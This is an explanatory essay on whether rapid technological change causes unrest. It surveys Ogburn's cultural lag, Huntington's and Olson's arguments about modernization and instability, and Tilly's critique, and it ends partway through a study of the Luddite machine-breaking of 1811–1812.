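# Does technological change that outpaces social adjustment cause unrest?

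## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Since the early nineteenth century, writers on politics and economics have argued that new technology leads to riot or revolt when it spreads faster than people, laws and institutions can adjust. They have applied the argument to the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, to countries that industrialised quickly after the Second World War, and lately to robots and artificial intelligence. If the argument is right, unrest should be more common where the gap between the speed of technological change and the speed of adjustment is wider.

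Unrest here means collective action outside routine politics, such as riots, sabotage, illegal strikes and revolts. Votes for radical parties are a separate outcome.

### Cultural lag

The best-known account of the gap comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn. In a 1922 book on social change, he distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, goods) from adaptive culture (the customs, laws and forms of government through which people adjust to material things). Material culture usually changes first, and adaptive culture follows after a delay, sometimes of many years, which Ogburn called cultural lag. In the meantime, people live with rules that suited the old conditions better than the new ones.

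Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents in the United States. Before the factory and the railway, an injured worker could sue an employer for negligence. Ogburn thought this arrangement was good enough because tools were simple and accidents few. But from 1837 in England and 1841 in America, courts developed defences that let employers argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the injury, or that a fellow worker was to blame.

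Dangerous work meanwhile became common. Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870, so he estimated 3,500 deaths that year by applying a 1913 death rate of about one per thousand to the 3.5 million men employed in industry, transport and trade in 1870. He concluded that the country had needed workmen's compensation laws, which pay the injured without a lawsuit, from some point between 1850 and 1870. Germany had such a scheme in 1884, but the American states had none in force before 1910, apart from a few narrow schemes. Five states had laws by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915, and 42 of the 48 by January 1922. Ogburn took 1915 as the date of adjustment and put the lag at about half a century.

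His reasons for the delay included mundane ones, such as state legislatures that met only every second year. He also pointed to class. Workers felt the need for the laws, but society as a whole had to pass them, and such reforms often cost wealthier people money without bringing them any special benefit. This conflict of interest would have existed at any speed of change.

Ogburn discusses unrest only at the end of his argument. He wrote that if machines kept changing faster, lags might accumulate until people swept them away wholesale, and that "revolution" would probably be the word for it. He added that his analysis was not accurate enough for definite prediction. In his own example, accident law lagged for fifty years, with hundreds of thousands of deaths by his estimate, and the lag ended in legislation. The United States had violent strikes in those decades, including the railway strike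 of 1877, but Ogburn did not trace any of them to accident law. His example is therefore evidence that lags cause harm, but only weak evidence about whether they cause revolt.

Writers on technology policy now call much the same idea the "pacing problem". *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes the author Larry Downes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally."

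### Three versions of the claim

Ogburn applied cultural lag to accidents, forestry, the family and city government, which makes the idea too broad to test as a theory of unrest. Three narrower claims are easier to test because each implies that different people are likely to rebel.

In the displacement version of the claim, machines destroy livelihoods faster than people can find new ones. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of most of its pay, because a machine or program does the work. Labour-saving technology, which produces the same output with less human work, does not always displace workers, because an employer may keep everyone on and sell more, or reduce the workforce as people retire. Ogburn took the danger seriously. Kim and Solovey (2022) show in *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'* that his views on technological unemployment were closely connected to his idea of cultural lag.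 If this version is right, rioters should come mainly from the trades that the machines replaced and from the places where employers installed them.

In the expectations version of the claim, technological change can cause unrest without job losses. Schools, cities and mass media lead people to want more from life and from government, and institutions cannot adapt fast enough to handle the new demands. The standard form of this version is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's gap hypothesis. Under it, the people who take part in unrest might be students and recent arrivals in the city, many of them better off than their parents.

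In the communication version, a new medium spreads dissent faster than the authorities can respond. People learn that others share their grievance, and they can agree on when and where to act. Unrest should then follow the arrival of the medium even where the local economy has not changed, and it should fade if governments learn to censor the medium or use it themselves.

The three versions of the claim are usually hard to distinguish in real cases. A town may get power looms, a school and a newspaper within the same ten years, and a riot there would fit all three.

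### Objections to the idea of lag

Critics have often accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change. Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, finds plenty of sentences that support the charge, but also others in which Ogburn called inventions only one source of change. From the mid-1940s Ogburn put more stress on other causes and on people's relative freedom to choose. The legal scholar Kaminski (2023) raises a related difficulty about the claim that technology "disrupts" law. The word implies that influence runs only one way, and "technology" in such discussions almost always means the social adoption and use of a device. People adopt devices for reasons, so unrest could itself cause technological change, for example if mill owners bought machines because their workers kept striking.

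The sociologist C. Wright Mills (2000) argued in *The Sociological Imagination*, first published in 1959, that talk of lag hides an opinion about what ought to change: "Judgments are thus disguised as statements about a time sequence." He complained that people who used the term rarely looked at the interest groups behind the different rates of change. He also argued that technology itself had often advanced more slowly than it could have, as in the 1930s, and in household equipment and personal transport when he was writing.

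Hindsight is also a problem. Dating the start of a lag requires deciding when society should have acted, and Ogburn decided this for accident law after the laws had been passed. He partly conceded the point, noting that old arrangements appear to lag once somebody has thought of better ones, and that not every proposed reform is an improvement. In *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, Osborne goes much further and judges the hypothesis unmeasurable and unfalsifiable, partly because of bias in the selection of cases. This bias is the more serious problem for the study of unrest, because every society has some outdated laws, so a historian who starts with a revolution and looks backwards will always find a lag to blame.

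The absence of a new law does not prove that anything is late, either. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) calls the common view that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking "often wrong". According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a thesis on the history of the lag concept, the concept lasted despite these problems because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to do impartial measurement.

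These objections weaken cultural lag as a general rule more than they weaken the three narrower claims. A researcher can date a machine's arrival in a town and count the riots there without first deciding what the law should have been.

### Is change getting faster?

Many versions of the argument assume that change is accelerating. Alvin Toffler made that assumption famous in *Future Shock* (1970), which he wrote with his wife Heidi. The book presented people and governments as overwhelmed by the pace of events, and linked acceleration to "malaise, mass neurosis, irrationality and free-floating violence". GZERO Media's *Maybe the future isn't so shocking after all* argues that the Tofflers put too much weight on acceleration and too little on society's ability to adapt.

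In *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021) tried to measure the speed of social change using American figures from about 1900 to 2020 on population, health, home life, religion, work, wealth, and law and order. They chose the indicators partly by using a psychological scale that ranks life events by the stress they cause, with the death of a spouse at the top. Most of the large changes came early. In 1935, 582 mothers died in childbirth for every 100,000 babies born alive. By 1956 the figure had dropped to 40, and by 1998 it was only 7.1. The suicide rate fluctuated more than twice as much in the first half of the century as in the second. They tentatively concluded that American society changed less between 1970 and 2020 than in the fifty years before.

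It is a rough measure, as they admit. A divorce rate can't be added to a life expectancy, so they reached their overall verdict by looking at many graphs side by side. They also left technology out on purpose, which matters because we would expect slow social change if institutions were falling behind technology. The figures count against Toffler's picture of daily life in constant upheaval, but they don't show whether Ogburn's gap has widened.

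Changes in work are easier to measure. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, tracked the share of American workers in each occupation since 1880 and found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period on record. The years from 1940 to 1970 were far more disruptive, as farm jobs disappeared and clerical work grew. Change sped up after the pandemic, but their measure of turnover stops in 2022, too early to capture much effect from language models. Turnover in the mix of jobs also doesn't show how many workers were displaced, since farming can shrink because farmers' children take other work, without anyone being forced off the land.

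Findings about the pace of cultural change also conflict. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) reports a shift in how long music stays in the charts and interprets it as a sign that cultural processes are accelerating. But *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared human technologies with animal bodies and found that change appears faster when measured over shorter intervals. People usually look at the recent past in years and the distant past in centuries, so recent change will tend to look faster whether or not it is.

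### Why riots, strikes, revolutions and votes need separate counts

Each form of protest has its own requirements, so signs of discontent cannot simply be added up and compared with the spread of machines. Only people who still have jobs can strike, though displaced workers can riot or vote. A riot requires a crowd willing to risk prison or worse, though it may last only an afternoon. Revolutions usually depend on the weakness of the state, divisions among the powerful and what the army does, so a grievance that produces a revolution in one country may produce only minor vandalism in another. Voting takes very little effort and, where the ballot is secret, carries little danger.

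One form of unrest can also replace another. Workers who get the vote may stop breaking machines and express the same grievance by supporting a radical party. What counts as unrest also depends on the law. Most strikes were illegal in Britain before 1824, so a walkout that counts as unrest in 1812 might be ordinary bargaining a century later.

People can also respond without protesting. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit (leaving a worsening situation) from voice (complaining or protesting about it). A weaver who loses work to a machine may emigrate, move to another town or take up another trade. A quiet district may therefore have adjusted well, or its angriest people may have left.

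### What a causal test needs

In an invented example, merchants install a herring-gutting machine in 500 of a country's 1,000 fishing villages, replacing work that villagers did by hand. Over the next ten years, riots break out in 200 of the villages with the machine (40 per cent) and 100 of those without it (20 per cent). A researcher would need the villages without the machine for comparison. A historian who studied only the places that had both machines and riots would never learn that most villages with the machine stayed calm, or that many without it had riots.

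The raw gap of 20 percentage points may still be misleading, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Suppose that in the ten years before the machine existed, 30 per cent of the villages that later got it had riots, against 20 per cent of the others. The share then rose by 10 points in the first group and stayed the same in the second. The machine would account for those 10 points, and the other 10 would predate it. This is correct only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups had nobody built the machine.

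That assumption could be wrong. Perhaps merchants bought the machine in villages where the gutters had begun to organise, and where trouble was coming anyway. To deal with this, researchers look for an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause. Say the machine clogs in hard water. Half the villages have soft water, and 80 per cent of those get the machine; among the hard-water villages only 20 per cent do. Riots break out in 33 per cent of the soft-water villages and 27 per cent of the hard-water ones. Nobody riots over limescale, so the researcher attributes the difference in riots to the difference in machines:

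(33 − 27) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.10

On this estimate, the machine raised the chance of a riot by 10 percentage points, at least in villages where merchants' decision to buy it depended on the water.

The definition says "only" because the method can fail if soft water is linked to rioting in some way other than through the machine. Soft water often runs off granite, and granite tends to make poor farmland. If the soft-water villages were hungrier, they may have rioted over bread, and the method would wrongly attribute those riots to the machine. Statistics cannot rule this out completely, but a researcher can check whether the soft-water villages already had more riots before the machine existed. Economic historians have applied this kind of test to the threshing machine and the English riots of 1830.

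Even a clean result would show only that the machine caused riots. Testing the claim about pace would also require comparing villages where the gutters lost their work in a single season with villages where the same machine replaced them gradually over twenty years. If both groups rioted equally, the machine would have caused the riots regardless of how quickly it took over.

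## Does faster change make governments less stable?

The previous section discussed whether faster change brings more revolts in villages. Political scientists have asked the same question about whole countries. Most worked with the expectations version of the claim, in which people's hopes grow faster than a government's ability to meet them. They usually measured change by incomes, schooling and the growth of cities, which depend only partly on technology.

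### Prosperity before the French Revolution

The idea that improvement can unsettle a country comes mainly from the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, written in the 1850s, he argued that France had grown richer in the twenty years before 1789 at least as fast as in any period since. He cited rising tax receipts and a report by the English traveller Arthur Young that French maritime trade had doubled in two decades. Royal officials who had once done little more than collect taxes and raise the militia now planned roads, canals and agricultural shows.

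Tocqueville also compared regions, and wrote that it was as if "the French found their position the more intolerable the better it became". The crown had reformed the most around Paris, soon to be the centre of the revolution. Forced labour had disappeared there, and officials assessed the main direct tax, the *taille*, in front of the people who paid it. Old institutions had changed least near the mouth of the Loire, in the marshes of Poitou and in Brittany, and these places fought hardest against the revolution.

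He gave two reasons. First, people put up with hardships that seem inevitable but lose patience once they see a way out, so a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform. Second, many more families had come to depend on the state paying its debts, which it had always done late. The state had become the country's biggest customer for goods and public works, and in 1789 it owed nearly 600 million francs. Merchants and bondholders, who normally dislike political upheaval, therefore demanded reform more loudly than anyone.

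The regional comparison is weaker than it looks because Paris was the capital, and a revolution would probably have centred there whatever had happened to the *taille*. The prosperity Tocqueville described also came much more from trade, farming and public works than from machines, so his evidence is about growth and reform, and only indirectly about technology.

### How growth can create discontent

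The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast economic growth makes poor countries less stable, because it pulls people out of the social positions they are used to, whether they gain or lose by it. By the early 1960s, American officials widely assumed instead that growth would make these countries peaceful, and they gave foreign aid partly for that reason.

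Most people can become poorer even while their country gets richer. Suppose five families earn 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 coins a week, so the average and the middle income are both 10. After a railway arrives, they earn 6, 7, 8, 12 and 27. The average has risen to 12, but the middle income has fallen to 8 and three of the five families are poorer. Olson added that fast growth requires investment, which leaves less to consume, and that it often brings inflation in which prices rise faster than wages. Societies new to growth also have few arrangements for helping the unemployed.

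People who gain from change can cause unrest too. The family with 27 coins has money but no title, connections or say in government, and it may want all three. Ties of caste, guild and extended family also loosen as people move to the cities, where protests are easier to organise and new ideas spread faster.

Olson's examples included Russia under the last tsar and Cuba before Fidel Castro. *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006), a retrospective essay in The American Interest that borrows his title, finds his argument at least half right but some of his examples poor. Olson took a rising communist vote in post-war Czechoslovakia as a sign of discontent, although the elections were controlled. The essay also points to Japan and West Germany, where very fast growth after 1945 made politics calmer. It attributes the difference to clear rules, largely imposed by the occupying Allies.

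Olson expected the claim to hold better in poor countries than in rich ones, because rich countries' institutions had developed amid constant change and become more flexible. He thought it fitted the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all. He also excluded routine palace coups, which depend more on events inside the army than on the economy. These limits make the thesis more plausible, but a list of upheavals is still weak evidence for it.

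### Huntington's three ratios

In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, the fullest statement of the theory, Huntington (1968) argued that countries are stable once they are rich and educated but unstable while they are becoming so: "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability." He thought a purely traditional society would also be stable, though none was left by the 1960s.

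The theory has two key terms. Social mobilization is the process by which schooling, cities and mass media detach people from old ways of life and raise their aspirations. Political institutionalization is how far parties, courts and governments are established, adaptable and able to absorb new demands. Huntington linked them in three steps, each written as a ratio:

social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration

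social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation

political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

In the first step, people want more than the economy can provide. In the second, they look for a way to get ahead. Frustrated villagers can move to the city, and a frustrated clerk might start a business. Huntington thought that most modernizing countries offered few such openings, because a small elite or foreign companies owned the land and wealth, and ethnic minorities often dominated trade. Ambitious people therefore turned to politics. In the third step, their demands reach a government that may or may not have parties and courts able to handle them. Substituting each ratio into the next gives a single formula:

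instability = social mobilization ÷ (economic development × mobility opportunities × institutionalization)

In an invented country, all four quantities start at 1. Ten years later, social mobilization has doubled to 2, economic development has reached 1.25, mobility opportunities have not changed, and a quarrel between the president and the courts has cut institutionalization to 0.8. Frustration is 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6. Participation is also 1.6 because mobility opportunities are still 1, and instability is 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2, twice its starting level. If the government had instead strengthened its parties and courts enough to raise institutionalization to 1.6, instability would have stayed at 1. Huntington concluded that governments should build institutions before they widen participation.

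Nobody knows how to obtain the numbers this arithmetic requires. Suppose that over ten years a country's literacy rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, while the share of its people living in cities rose from 30 to 33 per cent. Social mobilization doubled if measured by literacy, but rose only to 1.1 times its starting level if measured by the share living in cities. With the second measure, frustration is 1.1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88, so it has fallen rather than risen. The theory has no rule for choosing between the two measures or combining them. Defining a 20 per cent weakening of a court system is even harder.

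Huntington also wrote of a "gap" between aspirations and their satisfaction, but measuring a gap requires subtraction, and literacy cannot be subtracted from dollars. Using ratios avoids that problem but assumes that doubling people's chances of advancement exactly halves their participation in politics. He gave no evidence for such exact proportions, so the ratios are best read as a list of what raises instability and what lowers it.

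The formula does not include time either, so a country that goes through a given set of changes in ten years gets the same score as one that takes a century. Speed matters only if it makes mobilization grow faster than the other three quantities. Huntington believed it had this effect, because European countries had usually faced their crises one at a time while the new states of Asia and Africa faced them all at once. He cited the historian Cyril Black's estimates of how long countries took to consolidate a modernizing leadership. England took 183 years, from 1649 to the Reform Act of 1832, and the United States took 89, from 1776 to 1865. For 21 countries that began in the early twentieth century, the average was 29 years.

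These dates don't show that slow change kept the peace. England's period began with the execution of a king and included the revolution of 1688, and the American period began with a revolution and ended with a civil war.

### What Huntington's figures show

Huntington collected statistics from other researchers' studies, mostly of the 1950s and early 1960s. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1.

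| What Huntington compared | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and deaths from domestic violence | 53 | −.43 |
| The same, in countries with incomes below $500 a head | 34 | −.07 |
| "Frustration" and political instability | 62 | .50 |
| Growth in primary schooling and political instability | 70 | .61 |
| Overall pace of modernization and political instability | 67 | .647 |

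The first two rows count against Olson. In the full group, faster growth went with less violence. None of the seven fastest-growing countries had as many as 10 deaths per million people from domestic violence between 1950 and 1962, while five of the six slowest did. Huntington replied that rich countries tended to be both calmer and faster-growing, which would produce a negative correlation even if growth had no effect. This is a fair point, and the correlation almost disappears among the poorer countries, but −.07 is no evidence that growth is destabilizing. Huntington also claimed that growth does go with instability in the very poorest countries, but he gave no separate correlation for them.

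The evidence on frustration supports him better. Of the 36 countries that the researchers classed as frustrated, only two (the Philippines and Tunisia) were highly stable. Of the 26 classed as satisfied, six were highly unstable, including France, Belgium and Argentina. The correlation between frustration and instability was .50, so frustration statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in instability. However, the researchers inferred frustration from national statistics such as literacy and income, without asking people how they felt. The result therefore shows that countries with high literacy and low incomes tended to be unstable, which could have causes other than frustration.

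The last two rows come closest to a test of pace. The .647 is for the relationship between combined changes in things such as schooling, radios, city populations and infant mortality from 1935 to 1962 and instability from 1955 to 1961. This is strong by the standards of such work. But the two periods overlap, so some of the change may have followed the instability, as when a new regime builds schools. Many of the fastest-changing countries were also newly independent, with disputed borders and inexperienced governments. Huntington himself noted that colonial rule and ethnic division seemed to predict insurgency much better than poverty did.

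In his figures, unrest in poorer countries was clearly linked to rapid growth in schooling and other kinds of social mobilization, but not to growth in income. Writers often treat these two kinds of change as one. None of the figures measures the arrival of labour-saving machines.

### Tilly's reply

The sociologist Charles Tilly had spent years compiling records of riots, revolts and other clashes in Europe, and they did not match what Huntington's theory implied. In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?*, Tilly (1973) called the theory one of the most sophisticated of its kind but criticized it thoroughly.

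Tilly's first complaint was that the argument risks being circular. Huntington judged institutions by their adaptability, complexity, autonomy and coherence. If a historian infers from a government's fall that it was not adaptable, weak institutions will precede every revolution by definition. Huntington wrote that the great revolutions had struck centralized monarchies, narrow dictatorships and colonies that had little capacity to admit new groups. Tilly asked how anyone could have known in advance that these governments lacked that capacity, when many other monarchies, dictatorships and colonies had survived.

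The Soviet Union later became a difficult case for Huntington's argument, because he had ranked it with the United States and Britain in political development. In his foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama compared the Soviet Union's apparent strength to a Potemkin village.

Researchers can partly avoid this circular reasoning by measuring institutions before instability begins. Huntington sometimes did this, for instance by using the age of a country's main political parties. But party age is not fully independent of instability, since armies often ban parties after a coup.

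Tilly also objected that nearly all the evidence compared different countries over a few years, which cannot show what happens when change speeds up within one country. He pointed to Ted Gurr's study of more than 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries and territories between 1961 and 1965. Gurr, too, first found conflict concentrated in fairly poor countries. But when he looked for causes, he generally ruled out the pace of industrialization and urbanization in favour of factors such as discrimination, religious division, foreign support for dissidents and governments that people regarded as illegitimate.

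In Tilly's records of France since 1830, periods of rapid urbanization tended to have less collective violence than other periods. A plausible reason is that people who have just left a village have left the neighbours and associations with whom they could have acted, and need years to form new ones. The finding comes from one country and describes a broad tendency, but it goes against the view that crowds of uprooted newcomers cause revolts. Huntington had also observed that the poorest residents of fast-growing cities were often passive or even conservative, but he did not revise the general theory.

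### Groups that contend for power

Tilly's alternative starts with organised groups instead of discontented individuals. A government controls the main means of force. Some groups, which he called members of the polity, can regularly get what they want from it. Others, the challengers, make demands without being able to count on a hearing. A group becomes able to compete at all by mobilizing, which in Tilly's usage means gaining joint control of resources such as money, land, information or weapons. (Huntington's "social mobilization" refers to a change in people's outlook, so the two terms are easily confused.)

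Violence usually occurs when one group makes a claim and another group, or the government, resists it. It should therefore be most common when groups are gaining or losing a place in the polity. Most violent clashes in Europe grew out of meetings, strikes and demonstrations that would normally have been peaceful, and Tilly found that soldiers and police caused most of the injuries.

He defined a revolution as a period in which two or more rival blocs each claim to be the rightful government. Three conditions seemed necessary: a group or coalition that claims to govern, substantial support for that claim, and a government that cannot or will not suppress it. A revolution is more likely when the challengers ally with insiders.

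His opening example was Palermo, where the first revolution of 1848 broke out. Sicily was poor and had little industry. Liberals in the city called a revolt for the king's birthday in January, armed farm workers came in from the countryside, and by mid-February revolutionary committees ran almost the whole island. But the farm workers were seizing land while the committees were trying to limit reform, and by May 1849 the king had regained control of the island.

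Large economic changes still matter in this account, but indirectly. Industry can create new groups, take resources away from old ones and change what a government can afford. War can have as large an effect, because a defeated state may lose control of its army. Tilly concluded that there is "no reliable and regular sense in which modernization breeds revolution".

Tilly's theory is also close to circular. He defines a revolution as a contest between two would-be governments, and his conditions for one are a rival claimant, supporters for that claimant, and a government that fails to suppress them. Those conditions nearly describe a revolution, and Tilly admitted that they added little to his definition. The theory is strongest in its earlier steps, where researchers can look for membership lists, strike funds and troop numbers before a revolution begins.

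Tilly and the sociologist David Snyder had already published a test in 1972 of whether the number of people involved in collective violence followed economic hardship or political conflict, using yearly figures for France from 1830 to 1960. They measured hardship by prices and industrial output, including how these compared with recent years, since expectation theories hold that people judge their situation by what they are used to. They measured political conflict by government repression and national political activity, such as elections. The hardship measures explained very little, and the political measures did better.

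The test is stronger evidence against theories of hardship than against theories of technology, because it included no measure of machines or displacement. National averages can also hide a disaster in a single trade or district. It is hard to tell whether repression causes violence, since governments arrest more people when there are more riots.

### Growth and civil war

Later researchers had data on more countries and longer periods, and most of them studied civil war, a much more extreme outcome than a riot. *Affinity and Hostility in Divided Communities* (2015) summarises two studies of why Africa had so many civil wars. Elbadawi and Sambanis pointed to poverty, low education and dependence on natural resources. Collier and Hoeffler found that lower incomes raised the risk of conflict, and reasoned that a rebellion needs enough money to field an army that can match the government's,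 which is harder when the government is well funded. Their explanation is closer to Tilly's emphasis on resources than to Huntington's on frustration.

Poverty and war can each cause the other. To isolate the effect of income on war, the economists Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall as an instrumental variable, because it affects farm incomes but neither rebels nor governments control it. In a 2004 study of 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999, they estimated that a fall of five percentage points in economic growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. But rain may also affect war directly, since floods can block roads and keep armies apart. Antonio Ciccone later disputed the link between rainfall and conflict.

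If these studies are right, the danger comes from a sudden fall in income, which is nearly the opposite of Olson's claim. An idea from the political scientist James Davies can reconcile the two. He argued in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp downturn. Olson thought this was compatible with his own view, since Davies was explaining when revolutions break out, while Olson was explaining how growth creates the conditions for them. Huntington listed cases that seemed to fit, including France in 1788–89, Russia in 1915–17 and Egypt in 1952. But this list, again, includes only revolutions. Recessions after long booms are common, and most do not bring down a government.

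### Iran in 1979

Iran's revolution, which came after Huntington's book, is probably the best-known case for the gap hypothesis. From 1963 the Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, redistributed land, built factories and sent young conscripts to teach in villages. Enrollment in higher education rose about sixfold by 1977. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, which greatly increased the state's revenue. Protests began to spread in January 1978, strikes shut down much of the oil industry that autumn, and the monarchy fell in February 1979.

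The historian Ervand Abrahamian, in *Iran Between Two Revolutions* (1982), argued that the Shah had modernized the economy and society but not politics. His policies enlarged the salaried middle class and the industrial working class, but gave neither group parties, unions or a parliament to press their demands through. In 1975 he replaced the existing legal parties with a single one. This is close to Huntington's third ratio, since the demand for political participation exceeded what institutions could absorb. Huntington had also described a "king's dilemma", in which a monarch who modernizes successfully creates the groups that will no longer accept a monarch.

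The students who took part in the revolution fit this explanation, but the bazaar merchants and Shia clergy fit it badly. Both were old groups with their own money, meeting places and networks, and both were losing ground to the state. The government had fined or jailed thousands of shopkeepers in a campaign against profiteering. In Tilly's terms, the merchants and clergy were established groups with the organisation to defend a threatened position. In his foreword to Huntington's book, Fukuyama combines the two explanations, describing merchants who joined radical students in opposing modernization that the state had pushed too fast.

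The sociologist Charles Kurzman doubted that any such explanation works. In *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004), he examined political, organizational, cultural, economic and military explanations and found that each left out too much. The conditions they cite had existed in Iran for years without a revolution, and the people hit hardest by the economic downturn were not the first to rebel. Until late 1978 the state looked strong, and its large army still obeyed orders. Kurzman argued that many Iranians joined the protests once they believed that enough others would join, and that they could not have known a year earlier that this would happen.

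This objection is strongest against claims about why the revolution happened when it did. Fast growth under a closed political system could still have raised the risk of revolution without determining its timing. Testing this weaker claim requires evidence from other countries with the same combination.

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew very quickly under authoritarian rule in the 1960s and 1970s, and none had a revolution. South Korea is the most useful comparison because its politics were turbulent. Huntington reports that literacy there rose from under 20 per cent in 1945 to over 60 per cent in the early 1960s, and that in 1960 the law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Students led the protests that brought down the government that year. An army coup followed in 1961, and then two decades of very fast growth. There were more protests,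 and soldiers killed many civilians in Gwangju in 1980, but the state did not collapse.

The order of events in South Korea supports part of Huntington's theory, since the government fell when schooling had expanded faster than jobs and survived once growth had created more jobs. It does not support the view that fast growth is itself destabilizing. It also leaves the difference from Iran partly unexplained, because South Korea's parties were weak and its rulers tolerated little opposition. Arguing that South Korea's institutions must have been stronger because it had no revolution would repeat the circular reasoning that Tilly described.

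### When rapid change slows adjustment

All of these arguments treat the speed of change and the speed of adjustment as separate. In *The Ideological Roots of Institutional Change*, Iyigun and Rubin (2017) argue that a new technology can itself delay adjustment if people are unsure how it will fit their way of life. The result may be what they call a conservative revival, in which a society faced with new machines returns to the values that worked in the past.

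In the mathematical model, output depends on technology, institutions and ideology, meaning the shared rules people use to interpret the world. Parents can pass on their own outlook at no cost, or pay for an education that prepares their children for new conditions. A ruler who lives off taxes decides how much to spend on better institutions. When a new technology is more productive but its effects are uncertain, both education and reform become risky. Cautious parents then spend less on education, and the ruler spends less on reform because fewer people will be able to use it.

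In the model, a small amount of uncertainty does little harm, but a large amount stops adjustment altogether. In one simulation, the measure of ideology rises from 5.00 to 6.17 without the new technology. When a very uncertain technology arrives, parents stop paying for education, ideology stays at 5.00, and the quality of institutions falls from 7.02 to 4.83. These numbers have no real-world units and only illustrate the mechanism.

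Iyigun and Rubin support the model with episodes from Ottoman, Chinese and Japanese history. As western Europe pulled ahead in the seventeenth century, Ottoman reformers such as Koçi Beg, an adviser to Sultan Murad IV, called for a return to the practices of Süleyman the Magnificent a century earlier. By the 1650s the Dutch Republic was collecting 42.5 per cent more tax than the Ottoman Empire from less than a tenth of the population, yet Ottoman writers blamed corrupt officials rather than the tax system. China's rulers reacted similarly between 1862 and 1874, when they adopted Western weapons and set up a modern foreign office but kept the old Confucian bureaucracy. Japan also began with conservative reforms, but after 1868 it rebuilt its army, schools and tax system within a few decades.

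These examples were chosen to fit a model and are not a statistical test of it. The model deliberately leaves out a common explanation for the same events, which is that powerful groups block reforms that would hurt them. It is also about stagnation, not riots. In China, the unrest came first. The Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1851, helped persuade the court that it needed modern weapons.

In Japan, avoiding a backlash at the top did not prevent one lower down. The new government introduced conscription, which made the samurai unnecessary as a warrior class, and in 1876 it abolished their hereditary stipends. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, and the new conscript army defeated them.

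## Did machines cause the textile riots of 1811 to 1826?

The English textile riots test the claim more directly than the national statistics that Huntington and Tilly argued over, because the crowds broke machines by the hundred. The rioters of 1811 and 1812 claimed to follow a fictional General Ludd and were called Luddites. The name probably came from Ned Lud, who was said to have smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Luddites were active in three regions, and machinery played a different role in the unrest in each.

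### Nottinghamshire: pay and cheap stockings

The knitters of Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire worked on the stocking frame, a hand-operated machine invented about two centuries earlier. Many rented their frames from hosiers, the merchants who sold the finished stockings. The knitters earned their living on the frame, so they had no reason to want it abolished.

The knitters objected to how hosiers used machinery. As Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they wanted fair piece rates, payment in cash instead of goods, and an end to hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also opposed "cut-ups", low-quality stockings cut and sewn from wide pieces of knitted fabric.

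Early in 1811, knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and removed the jack-wires from the frames, which stopped the frames without damaging them. They left the wires in local churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. When the hosiers did not give way, a crowd destroyed about 60 frames on 11 March. A public meeting on 26 March condemned the attacks but agreed to restore the old piece rates. After a few more incidents the district was fairly quiet until the autumn, as one would expect if the dispute was about pay.

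The attacks that resumed in November are harder to explain by pay alone. Trade had worsened, and more hosiers were using new wide frames, on which they could employ women for less than they paid men. On 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died from a gunshot, but the rest got in and destroyed all the wide frames. They left the standard frames alone, but later that month attackers also broke standard frames if women were working them or if the hosier had cut the rates. By February 1812 they had destroyed perhaps 1,000 frames, out of roughly 25,000 in the three counties. The terms of employment seem to have mattered more than the type of machine, although men had reason to fear losing their jobs to the wide frames.

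### Yorkshire: croppers and shearing frames

In the West Riding of Yorkshire, the machines did replace the croppers who attacked them. These highly skilled men finished woollen cloth by raising its surface fibres and cutting them level with heavy hand shears. The gig mill mechanised the raising and the shearing frame mechanised the cutting.

The attacks began near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812 and spread to Leeds in the following weeks. Except in the largest mills, the croppers soon broke most of the shearing frames or scared the owners into disabling them. About 300 people wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on 9 April. A few days later, soldiers and other armed defenders fought off an attack on William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, and two attackers died. At the end of the month, croppers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from market. After that, the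 movement turned mainly to raiding houses for guns.

The croppers were right that the machines would take their work. The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), gave the croppers' figures for 1806 to 1817. The number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72, and the number of machine-driven shears from 100 to 1,462. Of 3,378 croppers, 1,170 had no work by 1817 and another 1,445 had only some.

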